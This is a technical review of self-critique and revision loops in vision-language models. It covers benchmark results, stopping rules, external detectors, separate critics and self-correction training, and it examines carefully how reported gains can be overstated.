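Snorkel AI concludes that critique makes good answers worse and improves bad ones. The critic invented faults, such as a two-pixel discrepancy that turned a correct "yes" into "no". But because the tasks were sorted by their first score, some of the decline and improvement would appear even if the critique had no effect.

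If a model has an even chance of getting each task right, and the critique only prompts it to try again, it will average 50% on the new attempt, whether or not it got the tasks right the first time. Accuracy will fall from 100% to 50% on the "easy" tasks and rise from 0% to 50% on the "hard" ones, even though all the tasks are equally difficult. This is called regression to the mean. Sonnet's two groups did finish close together, at 56.9% and 60.0%, as if its first answers no longer mattered, but o4-mini's remained far apart.

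The two zeros in the last column were also inevitable, because a score of 0% can't get worse. Similarly, tasks that average 98.1% have almost no room to improve.

Very few tasks' scores changed. Three improved tasks can raise a group's average by 60 points only if the group has five tasks or fewer, and by the same reasoning o4-mini had at most five hard tasks. Sonnet's easy group had at most 19 tasks. That leaves at least 26 of Sonnet's 50 tasks in the middle band, for which Snorkel AI gives no results.

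Regression to the mean can't explain the fall in overall accuracy, because random changes would leave the average about the same. The critique therefore probably did some harm. Snorkel AI reports only the first and last scores, so we can't tell which round caused the harm.

The evidence does not fully support the advice to skip critique on easy tasks and run three to five rounds on hard ones. Following that advice requires recognising hard tasks without knowing the answers. Snorkel AI suggests using the model's initial confidence, but the experiment sorted tasks by their actual scores. A better test would sort the tasks using one set of drafts and run the critique loop on a second set, with a comparison group in which the model answers again without a critique.

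### Larger models

The most detailed accuracy curves for large commercial models come from text-only tests. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in law, mathematics and other subjects, with the few images converted into written descriptions. A response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist averaging about ten items. The models could revise up to four times or stop earlier.

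| Model | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

None of these models gained more than 2.1 points, even though their low starting accuracy left plenty of room for improvement. They could revise well when told what to check. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without marking which items its draft had failed, its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one round and 75.8% after four. The human critiques in *VISCO* had a similar effect on answers about images.

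Continued revision can also gradually lower accuracy. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), this happened to GPT-OSS-20B, an open text model, over repeated refinement because earlier errors in the context led it to make similar ones. It was among the models most prone to this, so its decline is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

The more recent *Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can both interpret and produce images, but it can't show whether repetition helps. In one task, the model edits an image, compares the result with the instruction and tries again. In another, it looks for mismatches between an image and a caption and then corrects the image. The cap is five rounds.

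Gemini 3 Pro finished with a combined score of 71.4 out of 100, GPT-5.2 with 70.2 and the best open model, OmniGen2, with 47.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models can improve themselves. They define a measure of the gain between the first and last rounds but report only the final scores, and a high final score may reflect a good first attempt. The separate scores for each skill are more informative. BAGEL, an open model, scored 57.7 for editing but only 7.2 for finding mismatches, which also suggests that criticism is the weaker skill.

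### Correct details lost in revision

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts both the errors that a revision removes from a caption and the correct details that it loses. A program extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the draft and the revision. It then compares the differences with a reference caption to classify each change as a correct or wrong addition, or a correct or wrong removal.

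Overall precision and recall can hide some of these changes. Suppose a draft caption mentions eight real objects and two invented ones. The revision removes both invented objects and replaces one of the real objects with another. Precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) rises from 80% to 100%, and recall (the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions) stays the same. But the caption has lost a correct detail that the reader may have needed.

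Zhang and colleagues observed that models prompted to correct their captions may remove correct descriptions and add hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, self-correction appears to have had almost no net effect, as object precision went from 81.1% to 81.4% and recall from 48.4% to 48.3%. They then trained the model by rewarding correct changes and penalizing wrong ones. After this training, self-correction raised recall from 64.1% to 66.1% and lowered precision only from 77.9% to 77.6%, so the revisions mostly added real details that were missing from the draft.

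Their method counts a correct addition as an error if the reference caption doesn't mention it, although Zhang and colleagues found this uncommon when the reference was fairly complete.

*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) used models including GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 to edit captions of aerial photographs. In the original captions, 7.0% of the mentioned objects were invented. When the editor was given a list of the words known to be wrong, the best result was 0.8%, achieved without the image. With the image and a detector's imperfect list, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 3.2%.

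An editor that can't see the image can delete whatever the list marks as wrong but can't add missed details, so deletion may account for much of its excellent score. Giving the editors the image barely changed the share of invented objects, but it made the captions more similar to the images and reference texts. This is indirect evidence that the edited captions were better descriptions, though a similarity score doesn't show which correct details they lost.

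Revision can add detail to a caption if the feedback identifies what is missing. *RICO* (2025) looks for missing details by generating a new image from the caption and comparing it with the original. If the caption leaves out the colour of a van, for example, the generated van may be the wrong colour. Two rounds improved captions from Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on every measure, including completeness. Because the feedback relies on a separate image generator, these results don't show that a VLM could find the same omissions by rereading its caption.

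### Where the gains level off or reverse

The rows in the table below use different tasks and measures, so changes in score from round to round are more comparable across rows than the scores themselves. The table includes Volcano and the five-turn medical loop from earlier sections.

| Loop | Models and task | Draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanogo and Ardiccioni, uncertainty-guided crops | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yes/no questions about objects | 75.9% | Rose to 80.6% in three rounds, with 60% of the gain in round one |
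| Liao and colleagues, crop check | Four VLMs, naming marked regions | 15% to 41% | Rose for two rounds on average, then nearly flat |
| Liao and colleagues, plain self-correction | The same | 15% to 41% | Fell in round one in seven of eight cases |
| Gautam and Harit, table checklist | Eight VLMs, questions about tables | 43% to 94% | Most gains by round one or two, but possible use of the answer key |
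| *From Stages to States* | Three VLMs, visual reasoning | Varies | Rose early, then small fluctuations |
| Yang and colleagues, H-GIVR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five sets of questions | 40.1% | 70.9% with one image description, 72.8% with the full loop |
| Volcano | LLaVA-1.5-based model, 96 open questions | 52% hallucinated | 49% with up to three rounds, too small a change to locate a peak |
| Snorkel AI | Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, 50 visual tasks | Not given overall | Down 10% after five rounds |
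| Five-turn medical loop | Six VLMs, medical images | 41.2% | Fell to 38.6% |
| *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* | Qwen3-VL-4B, drawing boxes | 79.6% | Fell to 17.0% at the last step |
| Lee and colleagues, text only | GPT-5, checklist problems | 27.5% | Peaked at 29.5% in round three |

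## Choosing a stopping rule

A stopping rule determines whether the loop runs another round and which answer it returns. The choice of answer is easy to overlook, but a loop can find the right answer in round one and still return a wrong one from round three. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem with oracle selection, which uses the answer key to pick the best answer in each sequence, but a deployed loop has no answer key.

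### The available rules

| Rule | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | A number chosen in advance | It revises answers that are already right |
| Critic finds no fault | A critique with a clear verdict | The critic accepts a wrong answer or keeps rejecting a right one |
| Answer unchanged | Two answers and a way to compare them | The model repeats a wrong answer |
| Low uncertainty | Token probabilities or several sampled answers | The model is confident and wrong |
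| Stated confidence | A confidence score in the model's output | The score hardly varies |

Most loops combine a cap with one of the other rules. Ahmadpour and colleagues stop when the model reports that its answer needs no refinement, and Liao and colleagues stop when the crop check agrees with the answer. Gautam and Harit describe a stricter rule for tables, which stops the loop only when the critic finds nothing to change and rates its confidence in that verdict at least 4 out of 5. They report an average of about 1.5 rounds. However, their printed critique prompt contains no instruction to give a confidence score, and their algorithm checks only for the words "No further changes", so the program may not have applied the confidence condition.

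The reliability of a no-fault verdict depends on the critic's accuracy. In the earlier example of 400 drafts, the critic accepted 270 correct drafts and 60 wrong ones. The loop would stop immediately on all 330, and 18% of them would be wrong.

Stopping when the edits become small is a sensible way to avoid pointless calls, but an unchanged answer can still be wrong. For example, a model may answer "six cars" twice when the image shows a different number. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine learning papers. It made most of its edits in the first few rounds, after which the text barely changed.

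A loop can also accept a revision only if it raises a score, and stop once the answer repeats. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) compared this rule with always replacing the old answer, using two sizes of Qwen3 on text reasoning problems. Selective acceptance did better after one round for both models, and most of the improvement came in the first round under either rule. With automatic replacement, the smaller model kept improving for three rounds, while the larger one peaked at round two.

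### Stopping when the meaning no longer changes

In *A Unified Hallucination Mitigation Framework for Large Vision-Language Models*, Chang, Jing and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT compare the meaning of successive answers, because two descriptions of a picture can agree without using the same words. In their system, Dentist, ChatGPT first classifies the question as perception or reasoning. For a perception question, ChatGPT writes up to three checking questions, the VLM answers them from the image, and ChatGPT corrects the original answer to match those replies. For a reasoning question, the VLM answers again step by step, and ChatGPT uses the new answer to correct the first.

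ChatGPT then checks whether the old and new answers conflict. If they don't, the loop stops and returns the old one. If they still conflict after three rounds, the loop returns the answer from round one, on the theory that an answer that keeps changing is accumulating errors. For example, if the initial count for the car park is six and the three revisions give eight, five and seven, the loop returns eight.

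The comparison prompt checks only whether the two answers conflict, so it can miss other changes in meaning. Suppose a draft mentions a bench that isn't in the photograph, and the revision leaves it out. The two answers don't contradict each other, so the loop would probably stop and return the draft, which still mentions the bench. A better prompt would check whether either answer contains a claim that the other lacks.

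Dentist raised overall accuracy on MMBench, a broad set of image questions, by 3.0 to 4.4 points for three older VLMs. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the stopping rule contributed. When Chang and colleagues varied the number of loops, accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell as the outputs became disordered. This supports a low cap on the number of loops, but it doesn't show that the first-round answer is the best fallback.

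### Uncertainty and stated confidence

*VisRef* (2026) stops a model's reasoning when the entropy of its possible answers falls below a threshold:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each answer. A model that is evenly split between six and seven cars has an entropy of 0.69, while one that gives seven a probability of 95% has an entropy of 0.20. The paper applied this rule to every method it compared, so its main results don't show whether the rule helps. Like Sanogo and Ardiccioni's uncertainty threshold, the rule can stop when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

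Asking the model for a confidence score is simpler, but the score may be nearly useless. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small VLMs on 100 food photographs that were blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, even when its accuracy fell to 22% on very dark images. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a score.

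The average probability that Qwen2-VL-2B assigned to the tokens of its answer was much more informative than its stated confidence. Ferdous measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Under strong glare, stated confidence scored 0.69 and token probability 0.91. That comparison rests on 13 wrong answers, and most of the others rest on fewer. On clean images the scores were 0.49 and 0.92, but the model made only one error. On the darkest images, where a warning was most needed, token probability scored only 0.62.

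Larger models have related problems. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) changed parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and checked whether its confidence in what it had seen changed too. In 64% to 73% of cases, the distribution of confidence scores stayed almost the same. Training the model to give better confidence scores made the scores even less responsive to these changes. A revision loop needs a score that differs between good and bad revisions. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that confident wrong answers came mainly from visual hallucinations, which a visual critique is supposed to catch.

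### Estimating whether another round is worthwhile

A loop can also apply the earlier break-even test to each answer separately, if it can estimate the chance that the answer is right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, do this with

expected gain = (1 − p) × f − p × s

where p is the probability that the current answer is right, f is the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. Unlike the correction and error-introduction rates, f and s cover only answers that the model actually revises. The gain is positive as long as p is below f / (f + s).

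In the 400-draft example, f and s are both 50%, so the boundary is also 50%. Of the 70 drafts the critic rejected, 30 (43%) were right, so revision is worthwhile. If 90% of all drafts had been right, 69% of the rejected drafts would have been right, and revision would do more harm than good, as it did for the stronger model in the earlier calculation.

Wu and colleagues estimate p from eight votes by the critic in each round, and f and s from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers. They call this rule VRR-Stop. A simpler fallback, VRR-Guard, replaces the best answer so far only if the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B on text-only school mathematics problems.

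| Rule | Ordinary loop | Loop with a faulty reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Always run five rounds | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| VRR-Stop | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| VRR-Guard | 81.0% | 74.2% |

In the right-hand column, the researchers gave the reviser an altered version of each problem, such as one with different numbers. The test is artificial, and VRR-Stop's 2.2-point lead over the first answer is within the margin of error. But the same five-round cap was the best rule in one setting and by far the worst in the other, so there is little reason to adopt a cap from another system without testing it.

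VRR-Stop needs a critic whose votes distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were only 3 points apart. Accuracy fell from 80.3% for the first answers to 22.3% with VRR-Stop, but only to 79.3% with VRR-Guard. The medical VLMs in Jin and colleagues' study had a gap of about 10 points, which is small enough to be a concern. VRR-Stop also treats the eight votes as independent, but a VLM that misreads an image may repeat the same error in every vote.

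If the loop has a trustworthy score for each answer, the decision is easier. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models improve computer programs and scored each version by running it. They kept the best version so far, and the expected improvement shrank as the score rose. Under those conditions, they prove that the best policy is a single score threshold. The loop should continue only while

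value of one point of score × expected improvement > cost of another round

The researchers set the thresholds on 50 problems and tested them on 50 others. After costs were subtracted, stopping at a threshold beat fixed caps of one to six rounds for all three models and at all four values they assigned to quality. A VLM that answers a question about a photograph usually has no comparable score. Its own confidence is the obvious substitute, and the next study tested it.

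### A gain that required the answer key

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan built a loop for locating objects and compared nearly every kind of stopping rule on the same outputs. Qwen3-VL-4B receives an image and a description of one object, and gives coordinates for a box around it. A program draws the box in red on the image and returns the marked image to the model, with an instruction to find what is wrong and give a corrected box. This process repeats once, producing three boxes for each of 505 test images. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

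Training had two stages. The first was supervised training on sequences of boxes that started from the model's own imperfect boxes and led to the true one, with a second VLM writing the reasoning for each correction. The second was reinforcement learning, which sampled eight sequences per example and rewarded the model mainly for how much its last box overlapped with the true one.

| Box returned | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
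|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last | 17.0% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when successive boxes overlap by 0.9 | 41.8% | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 41.8% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| First with confidence of at least 50% | – | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| First with confidence of at least 90% | – | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| Highest confidence | – | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best, chosen with the answer key | 48.7% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

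With an ordinary prompt and one pass, the untrained model scored 79.6%. The trained loop seems to gain 2.4 points (12 images) over that when the researchers use the answer key to pick the best of its three boxes. An earlier version of the paper reported only these best-box figures and concluded that the loop worked. But for both trained models, every rule a deployed system could use did worse than returning the first box.

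Revision explains only part of the untrained loop's fall to 17.0% accuracy. The loop's prompt had already reduced the accuracy of the first box to 41.4%, and many of the final outputs contained no readable box. Returning the last readable box instead raises accuracy to 48.7%, so on about 160 images the loop produced a correct box and then ended with an unreadable output.

A program can tell whether a box is readable without knowing the true one, so the rule behind that 48.7% is usable without the answer key, although Tripathy and Krishnan treat it as if it weren't. The rule scores 7.3 points higher than the loop's own first box but 30.9 points lower than the ordinary prompt. A loop with a poor first prompt can look helpful if the baseline uses the same prompt, so the baseline should be the best available one-pass prompt.

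### Why the model couldn't identify its better boxes

For the confidence rules, the researchers drew each box on the image and asked the model whether it was correct. They calculated the model's confidence from the scores it assigned to "yes" and "no". The correlation between confidence and overlap was about 0.22, so confidence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overlap. Average confidence was around 40%, although most boxes were correct.

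After reinforcement learning, the most confident box was the best one for 84.6% of images, but the first box was the best for 90%. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lowered accuracy because the model then revised more boxes that were already good.

Tripathy and Krishnan also grouped the images by the overlap of the first box. The table gives the share of images in each group for which a later box was better or worse.

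| First box | Share of images | Better / worse after supervised training | Better / worse after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap below 0.5 | 20–21% | 39% / 13% | 14% / 0% |
| Overlap of 0.5 to 0.75 | 13% | 28% / 55% | 7% / 10% |
| Overlap of at least 0.75 | 66% | 9% / 63% | 2% / 8% |

As in Snorkel AI's test, part of this pattern is inevitable because the scores start close to the limits of the scale. In the hardest group, choosing the best box with the answer key raised the average overlap from 0.10 to 0.20, so most of those boxes were still wrong. A system that could recognise this group might revise its boxes at little risk, but the grouping depends on the true box. Neither the length of the description nor the shape of the predicted box usefully predicted when revision would help.

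In a further test, Tripathy and Krishnan changed only the box drawn on the image before the first revision. With the model's own box, the average overlap after revision was 0.63 for the supervised model and 0.67 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Drawing the true box raised overlap to only 0.64 and 0.68. A deliberately misplaced box lowered it to 0.55 and 0.61, although the revised answers didn't move towards that box. They conclude that the model fails to use the evidence in the marked image.

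The training may also explain this. The model was always instructed to correct the red box, and the supervised examples excluded any first box with an overlap above 0.85, so it had little practice in recognising a good box and leaving it unchanged. It also was not told that the true box was a hint. A loop that allows "no change" might do less damage, but it would still need a way to determine when that response is correct.

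### Measuring the usable gain

Tripathy and Krishnan propose three measures for reporting such results:

best usable accuracy = highest accuracy of any rule that needs no answer key, including one pass

oracle gap = accuracy with the answer key − best usable accuracy

honest gain = highest accuracy of any usable rule that iterates − accuracy of one pass

| Measure | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
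|---|---|---|
| One pass | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Best usable rule that iterates | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best usable accuracy | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy with the answer key | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Oracle gap | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Honest gain | −7.3 points | −3.2 points |

The paper gives the honest gains as −11.1 and −3.8 points because it leaves out the confidence rules, even though its definition of honest gain includes them. The figures in the table take every rule into account. They slightly overstate the loop's gains because they use the rule that did best on the test images instead of one chosen beforehand.

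The honest gain is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether to iterate. A small oracle gap is harder to interpret, because a loop that never changes its answer has a gap of zero. A large gap indicates that the model produces better answers than it selects, so a better checker might help.

The study is limited because Tripathy and Krishnan tested one small model, with 2,400 training examples, two revision steps and one object per question, and measured confidence with a single prompt. They expect that a separately trained checker could change the result, especially on scenes that are harder or contain several objects, where a second look can help more. They also suggest rewarding the model for endorsing only correct boxes. Their measures apply to any loop, including ones that count objects or answer questions.

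### Choosing a rule on held-out data

The following procedure needs a set of questions with known answers that nobody used to develop the prompts.

1. Get a one-pass answer to each question with the best ordinary prompt. Then run the loop to its cap on every question, whatever the critic decides, and save each answer, verdict and confidence score.
2. Write down the candidate rules before looking at the results. Include "do not iterate", each fixed number of rounds and any rule based on a saved signal. Specify which answer each rule returns if the loop reaches its cap, and treat unreadable output as a failed revision.
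3. Work out what each rule would have returned. Suppose the saved counts for the car park are six, seven, seven and eight, and the true count is seven. "Do not iterate" returns six, a cap of one returns seven, stopping at an unchanged answer also returns seven, and a cap of three returns eight. This requires no new calls, unless a rule changes what the model receives in later rounds, as a decision step can.
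4. Choose the rule on half of the questions, using accuracy minus a penalty for each round that reflects its cost. If two rules are about equal, take the one with fewer rounds.
5. Compare that rule with the one-pass answers on the other half. Adopt it only if it wins by a margin set in advance and large enough to be unlikely by chance. Otherwise, don't iterate.

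## Giving later rounds better evidence, a separate critic or training

A stopping rule can only choose among the answers a loop produces. If the model overlooks the car behind the van in every round, no rule will return the correct count of seven. To produce the right answer in such cases, the loop needs a higher correction rate. Developers have tried to raise it by giving later rounds information the draft lacked, by having a separate model write the critique, and by training the model to correct itself.

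In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank kinds of feedback from formal checkers, such as proof software, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They report that demonstrated improvement is strongest at the top of this ranking and weakens further down. A question about a photograph has no formal checker, so the practical choice is feedback ranked between these two extremes.

### Evidence from a detector

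*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. It needs no training and works in five stages, which the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Suppose a VLM writes that there are six cars and a bus in a car park. Woodpecker picks out the objects, writes questions about them ("Is there a bus?", "How many cars are there?") and has specialist vision models answer them from the image. It then turns the answers into statements, such as "there are seven cars and no bus", and rewrites the original sentence to agree with them.

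*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) later found that Woodpecker lowered the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions only from 15.4% to 14.8%. On another captioning test, Woodpecker reduced coverage of the real objects from 51.0% to 48.9%.

*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a detector inside a loop. Its prompts cover yes/no questions, so the car park question becomes "Are there seven cars in the car park?" A model that counts six cars answers "no".

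1. The VLM answers and writes a claim that the image can settle ("there are seven cars"), with a type (existence, count, colour or position) and a target ("car").
2. SAM3, a separate model that outlines every instance of a named object, searches the image for cars. The system collects the outlines, boxes and enlarged crops.
3. The system turns these into short statements. The number of outlines gives the count, and the centres of the boxes give relative positions.
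4. The VLM judges the claim from this evidence alone. It marks the claim supported, contradicted or insufficient, gives a confidence score and cites the evidence.
5. The VLM revises its answer. A change goes through only if the verdict cites evidence and its confidence passes a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90. Otherwise the old answer stays, and another round looks for stronger evidence.

The loop runs for at most three rounds. Mao and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B and 9,000 POPE questions about MS-COCO photographs.

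| Version | Accuracy | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 87.37% | – |
| Plain self-critique loop | 87.44% | 6 |
| Detector alone | 87.50% | 12 |
| Full procedure without the detector | 87.58% | 19 |
| Detector images without the written statements | 88.61% | 112 |
| Full system | 89.45% | 187 |

The detector and the procedure each help little alone, but together they correct far more answers than the plain loop does. The written statements also help a good deal, which suggests that the VLM uses text such as "seven instances of car" more reliably than seven coloured outlines.

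Rounds after the first added little. Accuracy was 89.28% after one round, 89.45% after two and 89.34% after three, so the first round provided 92% of the gain and the third left about ten fewer correct answers than the second. The paper reports the second-round score as the result for the full system, which allows up to three rounds.

Accuracy on POPE's hardest questions rose by 1.3 points on MS-COCO and by 4.9 and 4.8 points on two other image collections. A detector doesn't share the learned associations that make these questions hard for a VLM.

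### What the detector and the zoom tool get wrong

A detector makes its own mistakes. SAM3 keeps only objects scored above 0.5, so if the half-hidden car scores 0.4, the system reports six cars without indicating any doubt. Kestrel retries with a lower threshold of 0.35, but only for existence claims. The confidence threshold for revisions doesn't help much either, because the VLM can be confident in its reading of a wrong report. The detector may also define "car" more broadly than the user does and count the van.

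Some of the evidence also comes from the VLM itself. For colour claims, Kestrel has the VLM describe the enlarged crop, so a systematic colour error can go uncorrected. Qwen3-VL's results on MME, a test that scores each type of question out of 200, fit this concern. Its scores rose by 11.67 points each for count and position and by 5 for existence, but didn't change for colour. Each type has only 60 questions, so these differences represent only a few answers. MirageCheck has a similar limitation, because the same VLM makes all its observations.

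Zooming gives the VLM more detail, but the VLM still has to interpret it. Qwen's developers publish an example agent that can call a zoom tool while reasoning, and Mao and colleagues ran it on the same POPE questions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the ordinary draft.

| Image collection | Absent objects chosen at random | Absent objects that usually appear with those present |
|---|---|---|
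| MS-COCO | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| A-OKVQA | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| GQA | +0.7 | −3.2 |

With the questions about common objects included, scores fell by 0.7 points on average. Zooming seems to help when the model has no strong prior about which object is present. It seems to hurt when there is one, perhaps because an enlarged but ambiguous patch is easier to mistake for the expected object. The attention-guided crops described earlier raised accuracy on the hardest POPE questions, but they started from a much weaker draft.

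### New frames from a long video

Looking at a long video again can supply information missing from the draft. The system in *Reflect-R1* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 768 frames. For an hour of video, that is about one frame every five seconds, so a brief event can fall between frames.

For example, suppose the model is given an hour-long recording of the car park and asked what colour the van blocking the exit was. It first answers from the whole video, say "white", and retrieves frames that seem relevant. The same model then answers again from only the question and those frames, without seeing its first answer, and may reply that it doesn't know. Finally, it receives both answers, the frames and the video, and must search the video again before settling on an answer, even if the first two agree.

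Reflection without new evidence lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48.6% to 42.0% on LongVideoBench and from 61.0% to 54.0% on VideoMME, two sets of questions about long videos. Reflect-R1, which received new evidence, rose from 59.7% to 62.5% on LongVideoBench and from 60.3% to 61.7% on VideoMME, but it had also been trained on 120,000 examples. Video-R1-7B is a closer match for Reflect-R1 because it was also trained in video reasoning. It started at 59.9% on LongVideoBench and lost 1.4 points when it reflected without tools.

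The researchers then changed parts of the training and the procedure. These are the LongVideoBench results:

| Version | Draft | Blind check | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.7% | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| No blind check | 59.1% | – | 55.9% |
| Blind check not rewarded for abstaining | 59.2% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| No penalty for overturning a right answer | 61.8% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| All stages trained together | 61.2% | 57.3% | 61.8% |
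| Rewards compared across stages | 62.1% | 57.4% | 61.4% |

Without the blind check, the model's final answers were 3.2 points worse than its drafts, even though it could still search the video for new frames. The check was useful despite being less accurate than the draft. When training no longer favoured answering "I don't know", the check's accuracy rose by 4.6 points but the final answers got worse, apparently because a guess misleads the last stage more than an "I don't know" does.

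The draft from the version in the last row scored 62.1%, only 0.4 points below the full system's final answer. The 2.8-point gain is real for this model, but part of it makes up for a draft that other training could have improved.

Retrieval also fails often. On a test of finding the right moments in a video, the frames Reflect-R1 retrieved covered 21.9% of the reference moments. They usually looked similar to the reference frames, which may be enough to answer a question about the setting but not one about a brief event. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that later stages may be unable to correct an error when retrieval misses the evidence.

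### A separate critic

A separate critic can work from the same image, as long as it judges answers better than the model that wrote them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues, in *Critic-V*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, trained such a critic on planted errors. They had GPT-4o insert between one and five false details into correct answers, and three VLMs then wrote critiques of the altered answers. A critique scored well if the set of errors it named, C, matched the set of planted errors, G:

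match = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C|

Suppose an answer has three planted errors. A critique that names two of them and makes one false complaint scores 2/4, or 0.50. One that names all three but adds five false complaints scores 3/8, or 0.38, so the measure discourages long lists of objections. The researchers added a rating by a GPT model and used the combined scores to rank the critiques. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

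They tested one critique and one revision, with Qwen2-VL-7B writing the answers. In the Self-Refine version, the critic had no preference training.

| Version | MathVista (mathematics with images) | MMT-Bench (broad) | MMBench (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 61.4% | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Critic-V's prompt without a critique | 61.8% | 59.0% | 81.0% |
| Self-Refine | 63.4% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| Critic-V | 73.2% | 62.0% | 82.8% |

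Training the critic added 9.8, 4.2 and 0.7 points to the Self-Refine results. The effect varied by task, and on MMStar, another broad test, Critic-V lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 56.2%.

Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. In one training example, GPT-4o turned a man sharing a meal with his dog into a man and dog served by a robot waiter. A model's real mistakes, such as miscounting cars, are usually more plausible, so a critic trained on errors like this one won't necessarily catch them.

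The critic did not transfer well to a newer system. Ding and Zhang (2025) used it in *Sherlock* to criticise their own reasoning model, and average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 64.1% to 63.2%. Critiques from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer general model, raised accuracy to 64.9%. Ding and Zhang suggest that the weaker critics couldn't handle long chains of reasoning.

A second 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits per parameter, and it has to process the image separately. Zhang and colleagues report that each critique adds only a few dozen tokens, but that figure doesn't include the resources needed to keep two models available.

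If the critic is the stronger model, letting it answer is simpler and probably more accurate. With Critic-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 37.8% to 53.1% on MathVista, but Qwen2-VL-7B, the critic's base model, scored 61.4% alone. On seven of the eight benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B did better alone than either LLaVA-1.5-7B or DeepSeek-VL-7B did with the critic's help. In both published examples, the critique gives the correct answer outright, so some of the benefit may come from a second model answering the question.

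Using two models can take less compute than using one. On MathVista, Ding and Zhang used a separate verifier to criticise wrong answers and stop the loop once it accepted an answer. This reached 55.9% accuracy in 8.7 GPU hours, compared with 54.0% in 13.2 GPU hours for three rounds of self-correction.

### Training the model to correct itself

As with Volcano, training may improve the drafts as well as the corrections, so the table separates the two effects for three systems. Results for the second system are scores for detailed captions, and results for the other two are accuracy.

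| System and test | Draft before training | Draft after training | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock, eight benchmarks | 58.7 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| RePer, detailed captions | 51.2 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| VRRL, large mazes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.0 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| VRRL, large mazes, Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.6 | 29.2 | 52.2 |

Ding and Zhang built Sherlock from the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. They first taught the model to reason and to turn a poor answer into a good one. They then took good chains of reasoning, cut each at a random step, added noise to the image and had the model continue from the cut. In the car park example, the part before the cut might list the front row correctly, while the continuation might miss the car behind the van. They trained the model to replace the bad ending with the good one and leave the part before the cut unchanged.

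These stages used 20,000 annotated examples. The model then made its own training pairs from unlabelled questions by correcting each answer three times. If all three corrections agreed, the last one was treated as the better answer, even though a model can repeat the same error.

Three rounds of self-correction raised the finished model's score by 1.3 points, while its drafts scored 5.4 points higher than the original model's. In a more controlled comparison, every version used the same 20,000 examples. After ordinary training, drafts scored 62.0%, and self-correction lowered this to 61.8%. After both of Sherlock's annotated stages, drafts scored 63.2%, and self-correction raised this to 64.4%. Practice at correcting answers therefore improved the drafts as well as the revisions.

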